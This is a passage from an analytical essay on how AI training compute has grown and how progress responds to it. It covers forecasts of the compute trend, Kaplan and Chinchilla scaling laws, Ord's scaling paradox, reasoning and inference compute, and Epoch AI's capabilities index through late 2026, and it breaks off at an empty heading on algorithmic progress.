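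Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the trend using current cloud prices in *AI and Compute*, a January 2022 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. They estimated that the largest model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023, the largest model would cost as much as finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion), and by June 2026 more than the whole US GDP. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, this would delay the GDP date by only 11 months. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

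They described two limits besides money. The first was the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, a figure they thought was probably too high. Even with that many chips, by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend line would need all of the world's data-centre GPUs for three years. If their chip estimate were off by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year.

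The other was the difficulty of making so many chips work together. Megatron-Turing, a language model with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), was trained on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread across 280 of them. The chips must constantly pass results to each other, and when there are enough of them, they spend a lot of time waiting. Lohn and Musser called this arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

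Unlike Bergal, they expected progress to suffer. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest runs had grown by a factor of 300,000. They therefore thought algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower compute growth. They expected researchers to turn instead to specific applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed only 16 TPUs for a few weeks.

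Brian Chau made the most pessimistic forecast in a 2023 essay on diminishing returns in machine learning. He argued that the methods behind recent progress follow S-curves and had already stagnated or would probably do so within ten years. His main evidence was that developers had made enormous gains in hardware performance by moving from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then writing low-level code specifically for neural networks, but could make each of these changes only once. After that, a very good engineer gets only slightly more out of a chip than an average engineer does.

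Chau also thought that cost would soon replace a shortage of people who knew how to split up the work as the main limit on parallel computing. By one industry estimate, training a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million, and training one with ten trillion would cost about $30 billion. He added that new kinds of model start at a disadvantage because engineers have already optimised the code for the old ones. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 below 5%.

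### What happened to compute

The steep trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Returning to the trend line would have required training a model with 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, at a cost of between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

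Lohn and Musser wrote that compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, more or less uninterrupted, up to GPT-3, although they noted that GPT-3 fell below the trend line. Their own figures suggest a much sharper slowdown. They put GPT-3 at 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, only twice the 300,000 times that AlphaGo Zero had reached almost three years earlier.

The compute trend paused before companies had run out of money. Bergal calculated that the largest experiment in 2020 should have cost $1.3 billion, but Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million. One reader of Lyzhov's post suggested that disruptions in chip supply might have caused the pause, which would make it temporary. Another argued that companies won't pay for a huge model until they have a profitable use for it.

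A third explanation is that compute had never been growing 11.5x a year. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues studied 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Around the end of 2015, large companies began training a few systems, starting with AlphaGo, that used far more compute than any others at the time. The compute used to train these systems then grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

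OpenAI's 15 systems came from both before and after the jump, so a single line through them was very steep. Lyzhov started measuring just after it, when the record was already unusually high, and found almost no growth. Sevilla and colleagues are cautious about this account. They picked out the group of large systems by eye before choosing a numerical cutoff, and the group contains just 16 systems in their main analysis. But the six-month doubling barely changes when they leave the large systems out.

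Later data point to the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) reports that compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010 and attributes most of that growth to higher spending. For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of 5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

| Measured by | Systems and period | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent systems, 2012–2018 | 11.5x a year |
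| Lyzhov | largest runs, 2018–2021 | less than 2x in three years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | milestone systems, 2010–2022 | 4.4x a year |
| Sevilla and colleagues | unusually large systems, 2015–2022 | 2.3x a year |
| Epoch AI | notable models, since 2010 | 4.4x a year |
| Epoch AI | leading language models, since 2020 | 5x a year |

The measured growth rate still depends on the starting point over longer periods. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 3,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. Growth was 2.8x a year measured from AlphaGo Zero and a little over 4x a year measured from GPT-3. If compute had kept growing 11.5x a year after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in mid-2025 would have been about 50,000 times the size of Grok 4's.

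### How the forecasts did

Carey, Garfinkel, Bergal, and Lohn and Musser were all correct that compute couldn't keep growing 11.5x a year, and Brockman's prediction of five more years failed almost immediately. But whether growth slowed depends on which earlier rate one accepts. It has fallen by more than half from OpenAI's 11.5x a year, but it hasn't slowed at all from the 4.4x that Sevilla and colleagues measured. The 4.4x rate is the better baseline because it is based on many more systems and doesn't depend on one jump. It also makes the forecasts of a slowdown less impressive, because the trend they correctly predicted would end was partly an accident of which systems OpenAI had counted.

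None of them forecast how fast compute would grow afterwards, which was the more useful question. The 2020 optimist did, but the forecast of 2.5x to 3.2x a year was too low. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5x a year, while the optimist expected budgets to grow roughly 2x to 2.5x. Bergal's arithmetic was correct, but it assumed a rate of spending growth that nobody sustained. At 3.5x a year, going from $10 million to $200 billion would take about eight years instead of four.

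The ceiling remains untested, because no known training run has come close to $200 billion. But that amount no longer looks extreme for AI as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the industry's yearly capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion.

Slower growth also delayed Carey's milestone, the compute needed to simulate a brain through 18 years of life. Training Grok 4 took about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, just short of his median figure. On the old trend, AI training would have reached that figure around the end of 2021.

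Lohn and Musser were right about cost but too pessimistic about how soon chip supply and coordination would hold developers back. Larger clusters of chips have been the main source of growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they thought a country could afford. By their assumptions, training it would take about 4.9 million petaflop/s-days of compute, and xAI, a private company, used more than that within four years. They also read the long wait for GPT-4 as a sign that OpenAI had turned from training larger models to selling products based on GPT-3, but GPT-4 came out 14 months after their report.

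Their doubts about algorithms are harder to assess. Matching AlexNet took 25 times less compute after six years, so efficiency improved about 1.7x a year. Combined with 11.5x annual growth in compute, that made effective compute grow about 20x a year. With compute growing 5x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 4x a year to maintain that rate. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a historical range of 2–6x, so efficiency may or may not have improved fast enough. A reader of *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* also objected to measuring efficiency on tasks that researchers have already solved, since reaching a known solution with less compute is much easier than finding the solution. If so, the 1.7x overstates how quickly algorithms were improving on unsolved problems.

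Garfinkel's forecast depended on how fast compute was growing and on that growth slowing. If compute was actually growing 4.4x a year, people had still underestimated how much compute progress takes, but by less than he thought. A return to Moore's Law would then cut progress to about a quarter of its former pace, rather than a seventh. Compute growth hasn't slowed to that rate, so his prediction of a slowdown hasn't been properly tested. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, progress sped up from 6 points a year to 14 in September 2024, with no matching change in the growth of training compute. These rates can't show whether progress since 2018 has been slower than in AlexNet's day, because they come from modern language models.

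Chau's ten-year forecast of stagnation runs until 2033, so it could still come true. But he also wrote that AI progress was already slowing or close to it, and that economists should assume capabilities close to those of 2023. Both claims were wrong. Much of the later improvement came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers introduced them more than a year after his essay. He was right that further scaling would depend on money, but he underestimated how much companies would spend. For a while, his view of hardware looked more accurate. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

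## What more compute buys: scaling laws for training and for answering

The pace rule depends on both growth in resources and the cost ratio, which AI developers can measure before they commit to a large training run. They train many small models with different amounts of compute, record how well each one does and fit a curve. The resulting scaling laws usually predict a language model's loss, a measure of its error.

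A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where log is the natural logarithm and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 6 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.25%, and a model with a loss of 3 gives it about 5%.

### The 2020 law

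Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they chose the best model size for each budget and had plenty of data, the loss followed

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

*C* is training compute and *C*₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the model's vocabulary. The relation reportedly holds over eight orders of magnitude in compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds that nearly all studies fitting this kind of curve get an exponent of about 0.05.

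With an exponent of 0.05, doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Every further halving takes the same multiple, so if compute grew 5x a year, the loss would halve every 8.6 years, or fall by 10% every 1.3 years.

Each reduction in loss multiplies the compute needed by the same factor only if the reductions are equal in percentage terms. Going from a loss of 6 to 5 takes 38 times as much compute, while going from 3 to 2 takes about 3,300 times as much. Someone who measures progress in fixed amounts of loss would therefore conclude from the same curve that exponential investment can't keep up.

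### The floor in the Chinchilla formula

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero, but saw no sign of it in their data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The term with *N* is the loss from using a model of limited size, and the term with *D* is the loss from training it on limited text. Both shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow. The 1.69 remains because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model can't reliably predict the first word of a new document.

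Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so developers can also use the formula to decide how to divide a compute budget between parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*). Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with the same compute but with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the text.

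The published constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours in one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula. They put the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

If developers divide each budget optimally, the loss depends on compute alone. Pearce and Song (2024) show in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that the gap between the loss and the floor then shrinks as *C*^−0.155 with the original constants, so halving it takes 88 times as much compute. With the corrected constants, the gap shrinks as *C*^−0.178 and halving it takes 49 times as much. If compute grew 5x a year, the gap would halve every 2.4 to 2.8 years.

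That is much less than a million, but it halves only the part of the loss above the floor. Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, and only 8% of that is above the floor, so no amount of compute could halve the total. The table shows how much extra compute each further 1% cut in loss would take, starting from Chinchilla.

| Further 1% cut in loss | Power law without a floor | Floor of 1.82 |
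|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2x | 2.1x |
| Fifth | 1.2x | 4.7x |
| Eighth | 1.2x | over 10,000x |
| Ninth | 1.2x | impossible |

With the original floor of 1.69, the thirteenth cut would be the first impossible one, instead of the ninth. Because of the floor, each successive cut of the same percentage in total loss multiplies the compute required by more than the last one did. The multiple stays constant only if each step instead halves the gap between the loss and the floor.

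The two laws agree better than they seem to. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's. They counted compute as Kaplan had, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and fitted a curve without a floor. They got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069, compared with the 0.057 they quote from Kaplan's study. The loss of small models is so far above the floor that the floor barely affects the shape of the curve. The millionfold figure is therefore a fair summary of what Kaplan and colleagues saw, but a poor guide to models the size of Chinchilla or larger.

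The formula with a floor can also fail outside the range of the data used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on models that used more compute than those in the fit, and finds that the formula's predictions get worse as the difference in compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slope can change from one regime to another. The last few rows of the table depend heavily on the exact floor, which researchers know only approximately.

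### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have misread these laws, which show very poor returns even though scaling has produced impressive systems.

Ord's first example is a pair of charts from OpenAI's release of o1, a reasoning model. Accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics competition rises in a nearly straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. Equal gains in accuracy therefore require exponentially more compute. Ord notes that in computer science this is usually a sign that a problem is intractable, at least with the chosen method. It is typical of brute force, or trying every possible solution in turn.

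The charts in the 2020 paper have logarithmic scales on both axes, and the software cropped them so that each line runs from one corner to the other, so how steep a line looks is not informative. On the compute chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, compute has to grow with the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters with the 13th and the amount of data with the 11th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable when the computation it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, but that power rarely exceeds three.

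Ord makes the same point with OpenAI's models. GPT-3 was a noticeable improvement on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. That is between the 49x and 88x needed to halve the gap between a model's loss and the floor, according to the two versions of the Chinchilla formula. Ord says that in any other field, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take it as proof that the approach wasn't working if it kept needing such increases.

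He gives algorithmic progress less credit than most people do. By the estimates he uses, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. But they lower the whole curve of compute against performance without changing its shape, so the next improvement still needs exponentially more compute.

Ord is right about the shape of the scaling curve, but the pace rule holds even if that shape doesn't improve. An algorithmic gain that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three every year adds as much to the pace as tripling compute every year. Brute force can also produce large gains while resources grow exponentially, as chess programs showed for six decades. Ord's argument does establish that progress depends on those increases continuing, so it is more fragile than a straight line on a chart suggests.

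Ord's own explanation of the paradox is similar. He sees AI's yearly progress as impressive but poor for the money spent. The people who first bet on scaling could accept this because the largest experiments were still cheap. A large company could afford a training run costing thousands of times more, and the possible benefits could justify the price. Ord also thinks that a much more efficient method probably exists, since humans need far less data. Someone who found it could run it on all the computing capacity that companies have built for the current method.

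*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) puts more weight on efficiency. It suggests reading compute in the scaling laws as "logical compute", the amount of work that a simple, standard version of the model would require. Better chips, lower numerical precision and models that activate only some of their parameters keep reducing the time and energy needed for that work, without changing the scaling law itself.

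Under Lu's equation, a flat yearly budget shrinks the gap to the floor by 25% in a decade if efficiency doubles every two years, and by 14% if efficiency never improves. But Lu's exponent of 0.063 is close to the values for curves without a floor. With Pearce and Song's exponents for curves with a floor, the gap would shrink by 50% to 55% if efficiency doubled every two years. Lu's paper offers an interpretation, not new measurements of how fast efficiency is improving, and Lu acknowledges that AI has no agreed rate comparable to Moore's Law.

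### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Most replies to Ord's argument start from the fact that nobody buys a language model for its low loss. Ord measures accuracy as one divided by the loss, which is one of many measures he could have chosen. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 doubles that measure but multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by 20.

Chinchilla shows that a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in ability. On a large sample of web text, it needed 0.667 bits to encode each byte, about 3.5% less than Gopher's 0.691. Under Kaplan's law, lowering loss by that much takes roughly twice the compute. Yet Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. In college physics, Chinchilla scored 46% and Gopher 34%. Chinchilla was trained on more text, which may have helped it on factual questions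 more than the difference in loss suggests.

Thresholds can make the difference even larger. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, gives the example of multiplication, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time gets a ten-digit answer right only 11% of the time. At 95% per digit it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though the error rate per digit fell smoothly. Lohn thinks the same might be true of complex tasks such as writing a best-selling novel or original malware, and suggests breaking them into parts that scaling laws can predict.

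Lohn, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast that the compute trend would soon break, also estimated how more compute would improve performance on a practical task, solving programming problems. OpenAI had published a scaling curve for how often its models solve them, and Lohn converted the compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train.

| Training cost | Share of programming attempts that succeed |
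|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The gains shrink from 10 percentage points for the first tenfold increase to about 6 for the second and an average of less than 4 for the next three. But each tenfold increase cuts the share of attempts that fail by about the same proportion, roughly a quarter.

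When Lohn wrote, a system that adapted GPT-4 for programming had already beaten the trillion-dollar figure by solving 94.4% of the problems. On this benchmark, finding a better way to use an existing model helped more than spending 10,000 times as much on training would have.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord and readers of his essays discussed whether any of these gains pay for themselves. Ben West pointed to OpenAI's claim that revenue from better models pays for the next increase in compute. OpenAI's charts showed both compute and revenue roughly tripling each year. Ord doubted that the compute had caused the revenue. If it had, revenue would scale with compute with an exponent of almost exactly one, even though the loss responds with an exponent of 0.05 and revenue also depends on competition, prices and the supply of new customers. He thought it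 more likely that rising revenue let OpenAI buy more compute. Two years of matching growth aren't enough to show which caused the other, and both effects could be at work.

Poor returns are easier to accept when developers can predict them. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code. A company that can do this knows roughly what loss it will get before spending $100 million, although it doesn't know which new abilities the model will have. Ord accepts that the scaling laws are remarkably smooth and long-lasting, and calls them evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

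### Compute for reasoning

Until about 2024, developers spent most of a language model's training compute on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. With reasoning models, they also spend compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The finished model can then use additional compute when answering, called inference compute, to write out a longer chain of reasoning or make several attempts and choose the best.

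More inference compute raises accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one correct answer is then about 10% with 10 attempts, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300. Real reasoning models do better than independent attempts because they can correct mistakes and build on earlier steps. But in OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy still rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, both in reinforcement learning and at inference.

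Ord warns that a logarithmic axis is especially misleading for inference. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but inference costs recur with every question. A point slightly further right on the chart can therefore mean that each answer costs ten times as much. This matters less when one answer is very valuable. A company might pay $100,000 to solve an open research problem if a $100 attempt had no chance of succeeding.

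Reinforcement learning has a different weakness. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens before getting any feedback on whether its answer was right. Ord estimates that this reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He also estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves results about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. At that rate, matching the gain from 10 times as much inference compute would take more than 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

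Reasoning models could nevertheless improve very quickly at first, because developers were using so little compute for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, to 10 units, adds only 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase, to 100 units, adds 82%, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. Progress from reinforcement learning can therefore be faster than the growth in total compute for a while, but once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of the total, the compute used for it can grow only about as fast as the total does.

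Ord thought in February 2026 that this burst was partly over. He estimated that the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold once more before it matched the compute used for pretraining. A second tenfold increase would be possible after that, since OpenAI had already used ten times more compute to pretrain GPT-4.5. He expected progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

In the same discussion, Ord argued that adding compute will become a less practical way to gain useful abilities even if the scaling laws hold, and said he wasn't predicting that they would fail. He estimated that AI progress would lose perhaps half of the help that scaling has given it since 2020. When West asked whether this meant one halving or repeated halvings, Ord said that it wasn't a constant slowdown and was hard to describe in detail. He also accepted that developers might keep finding new ways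 to use compute, in which case the long-run trend would be a series of S-curves, as Moore's Law arguably is.

Ord expects developers to keep scaling all three uses, dividing compute between them according to how much ability improves with each doubling, for example in a ratio of 3:1:2 for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. The arithmetic behind this rule supports a less pessimistic conclusion than his. If doubling pretraining adds three points of ability, doubling reinforcement learning adds one and doubling inference adds two, then doubling the whole budget adds six, twice as much as doubling pretraining alone. So after the burst ended, progress would still be faster than when pretraining was the only option. Ord expects the figure for pretraining to decline as high-quality text runs out, which would shrink this advantage. But even if more pretraining added nothing, the other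 two uses would together add three points per doubling, as many as pretraining alone used to.

Benchmarks may also overstate how broad the recent gains are. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and developers concentrate on the skills they care about most. According to Ord, benchmark scores are therefore a weaker guide to untested abilities than they were before reasoning models. If he is right, the cost ratio could stay constant on benchmarks while rising for work that is harder to check.

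### What a task costs

Larger models also cost more to run. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, and the cost of producing a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Lohn calculates that spending 100 times more on training produces a model that costs about 10 times more to run.

Developers can reduce the cost of running a model by making it smaller than the rule recommends and training it on more text. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss with 2.6 times as much text and 30% more training compute, and would cost half as much to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now do this deliberately. Their models look inefficient if only training compute is counted, but they save money once many people use them.

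*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark falls 5x to 10x a year. Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark on the leading models has risen 3x to 18x a year. These models cost more to run because they are larger and reason for longer, but they also reach scores that were previously out of reach.

Suppose a benchmark run on the best model costs $100. A year later, the same score costs $10 to $20, while a run on the new best model costs $300 to $1,800. By then, the new score costs 15 to 180 times as much as the old one. If that ratio stays constant, the pace rule implies that a customer with a fixed budget per task would see progress at 36% to 68% of the frontier pace. The range is rough because it combines figures from different benchmarks, but it suggests that much of the recent progress on benchmarks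 came from spending more on each answer, and that progress would continue more slowly without that growth in spending.

Ord suspects that the cost of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, is rising faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. He calls his evidence weak because it comes from a small, noisy set of METR's results. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while the underlying compute capacity grew 2.6x, so each unit of compute could handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as before.

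## Frontier models since 2023: has progress followed training compute?

The best AI models improved almost twice as fast after early 2024 as before, while the compute used to train leading language models kept growing about 5x a year. If the cost ratio is constant, the pace rule predicts no speed-up. Either some other resource grew much faster, or each step came to require fewer resources, or the measure of progress exaggerates the speed-up.

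### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't cover this whole period because, according to Epoch AI, models tend to reach the top of its scale within one to three years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the ECI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch. If one model has been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, the index can use it to compare an older model tested on the easy benchmark with the latest model tested on the hard one.

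It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.2, models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Capability rises by ten points each time, but the last rise adds only 10 percentage points to the score, compared with 38 for each of the others.

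Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI says absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. New results shift old scores slightly. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in one edition of the index and 126.2 in the September 2026 edition, which supplies all but the last row of this table.

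| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the record scores between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024, and scores rise by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Progress became 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% increase. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3x to 3.1x, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

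A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicts data from after the period it was fitted to. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, although several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. In the September 2026 data, the reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line rises 6.

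Since then the pace has been steady. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI fitted its reasoning trend to models released up to June 2026, and the line reaches 165.3 in early September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is close to the middle of that range. The data therefore look more like a single change of pace in 2024 than continued acceleration.

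OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Gains on one benchmark don't convert directly into index points, so these results are weak evidence of whether the trend has changed.

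### How much faster would resources have to grow?

If the cost ratio stays the same, the pace rule implies that making progress 1.9 times as fast requires raising the old growth factor to the power of 1.9. If compute is the only resource, its growth has to rise from 5x a year to 5^1.9, or about 21x a year. If algorithms had also been multiplying effective compute by 3 each year, effective compute was growing 15x a year and has to grow about 170x a year.

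| Size of the speed-up | Required growth, compute alone (was 5x) | Required growth, effective compute (was 15x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, low end of Epoch AI's interval | 8x | 34x |
| 1.4x, Epoch AI's estimate for METR's time horizons | 9.5x | 44x |
| 1.9x, central estimate for the index | 21x | 170x |
| 2.33x, reasoning line against non-reasoning line | 43x | 550x |
| 3.1x, high end of the interval | 147x | 4,400x |

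No broad measure of resources grew close to 21x a year. Training compute for leading language models has grown 4x to 6x a year, its cost 3.5x, and OpenAI's total compute about 3x. Even the smallest speed-up in the table would require compute to grow faster than it has. If compute kept growing 5x a year and algorithms supplied the rest, growth in algorithmic efficiency would have had to rise from 3x a year to 34x.

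The other possibility is that the same gain came to require a smaller multiple of effective compute. If effective compute grew 15x a year, a ten-point gain on the index required 26 times as much of it at 8.3 points a year, but only 6 times as much at 15.5 points a year. These multiples are calculated from the observed pace, so they only restate the speed-up. Testing the rule requires an independent estimate of the multiple.

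Comparing models within a family gives a rough estimate of how scores rise with training compute, because a developer often trains several sizes on nearly the same text with the same methods. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens each. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, took about 50 times as much compute as the one with 8 billion, and scored 129.0 on the index, compared with 115.4. At that rate, a ten-point gain requires about 18 times as much compute. With compute growing 5x a year and better algorithms multiplying its effect by another 3x, scores would rise 9.4 points a year, which is close to the actual pace before 2024 and well below the pace after.

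The result is different for the older Llama 2 family, where a tenfold increase in parameters, again with the same amount of text, raised the score by 15.2 points. At that rate, ten points would take only 4.5 times as much compute, and the rule would give 18 points a year, more than the index has ever sustained. The Llama 3.1 figure is probably the better guide, since its largest model was within about a point of the record when Meta released it, while the Llama 2 models were far behind. But the smallest Llama 3.1 model's score has a 90% interval of 104 to 121, and Meta used all the extra compute to add parameters, which isn't the most efficient way to use it. The comparison is consistent with a fall in the cost ratio after 2024 but is far from proving it.

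### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to pretrain GPT-4.5 as it had for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and scored 137.6, which was 11.4 points higher than GPT-4 two years earlier but lower than the 142.7 o1 had already scored. GPT-5 came out in August, little more than five months after GPT-4.5, and scored 150, a gain of 12.4 points.

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025), although OpenAI has published neither figure. If the resource in the pace rule is the compute used in the final training run, then it fell while progress sped up.

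Epoch AI's explanation is that reinforcement learning on a smaller model was giving OpenAI larger gains for the money than additional pretraining, and that applying it to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and chips. Epoch AI didn't expect this to last, because reinforcement learning can grow faster than the total training budget only while it is a small part of that budget.

xAI's models show how much this kind of shift can achieve. Epoch AI assumes that Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as Grok 3, and that this came to between 10% and 100% of the compute used for pretraining. Total training compute then rose by only 9% to 82%. Yet Grok 4 scored 146.9 on the index and Grok 3 scored 139.1, a difference worth about seven months of progress at the recent pace. Better methods surely contributed as well, so the whole gain can't be credited to reinforcement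 learning.

Final training runs are also a small part of what developers spend. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work outside the final training of released models. A cheap final run can depend on many expensive experiments that developers used to work out how to do it. This explains much of the puzzle about GPT-5, because OpenAI's total compute kept growing even if one training run was smaller than the last. It doesn't explain the speed-up, though, because total compute grew 3x a year, more slowly than compute for the largest training runs.

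So compute grew fastest for reinforcement learning and longer answers, both of which started from a very low level. (AI help with research is a less likely explanation for a change in 2024, because models that could do much programming on their own came later.) If this account is right, the pace should fall once compute for reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than the total budget. It hasn't fallen yet. The record rose from 156.2 with GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra seven months later. Toby Ord forecasts a noticeable slowdown starting in 2027, so these results don't refute his forecast.

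Outsiders can't determine how much each use of compute contributed. Estimates of training compute are much scarcer for closed models than for open ones, and scarcest for the recent closed models that set the records.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

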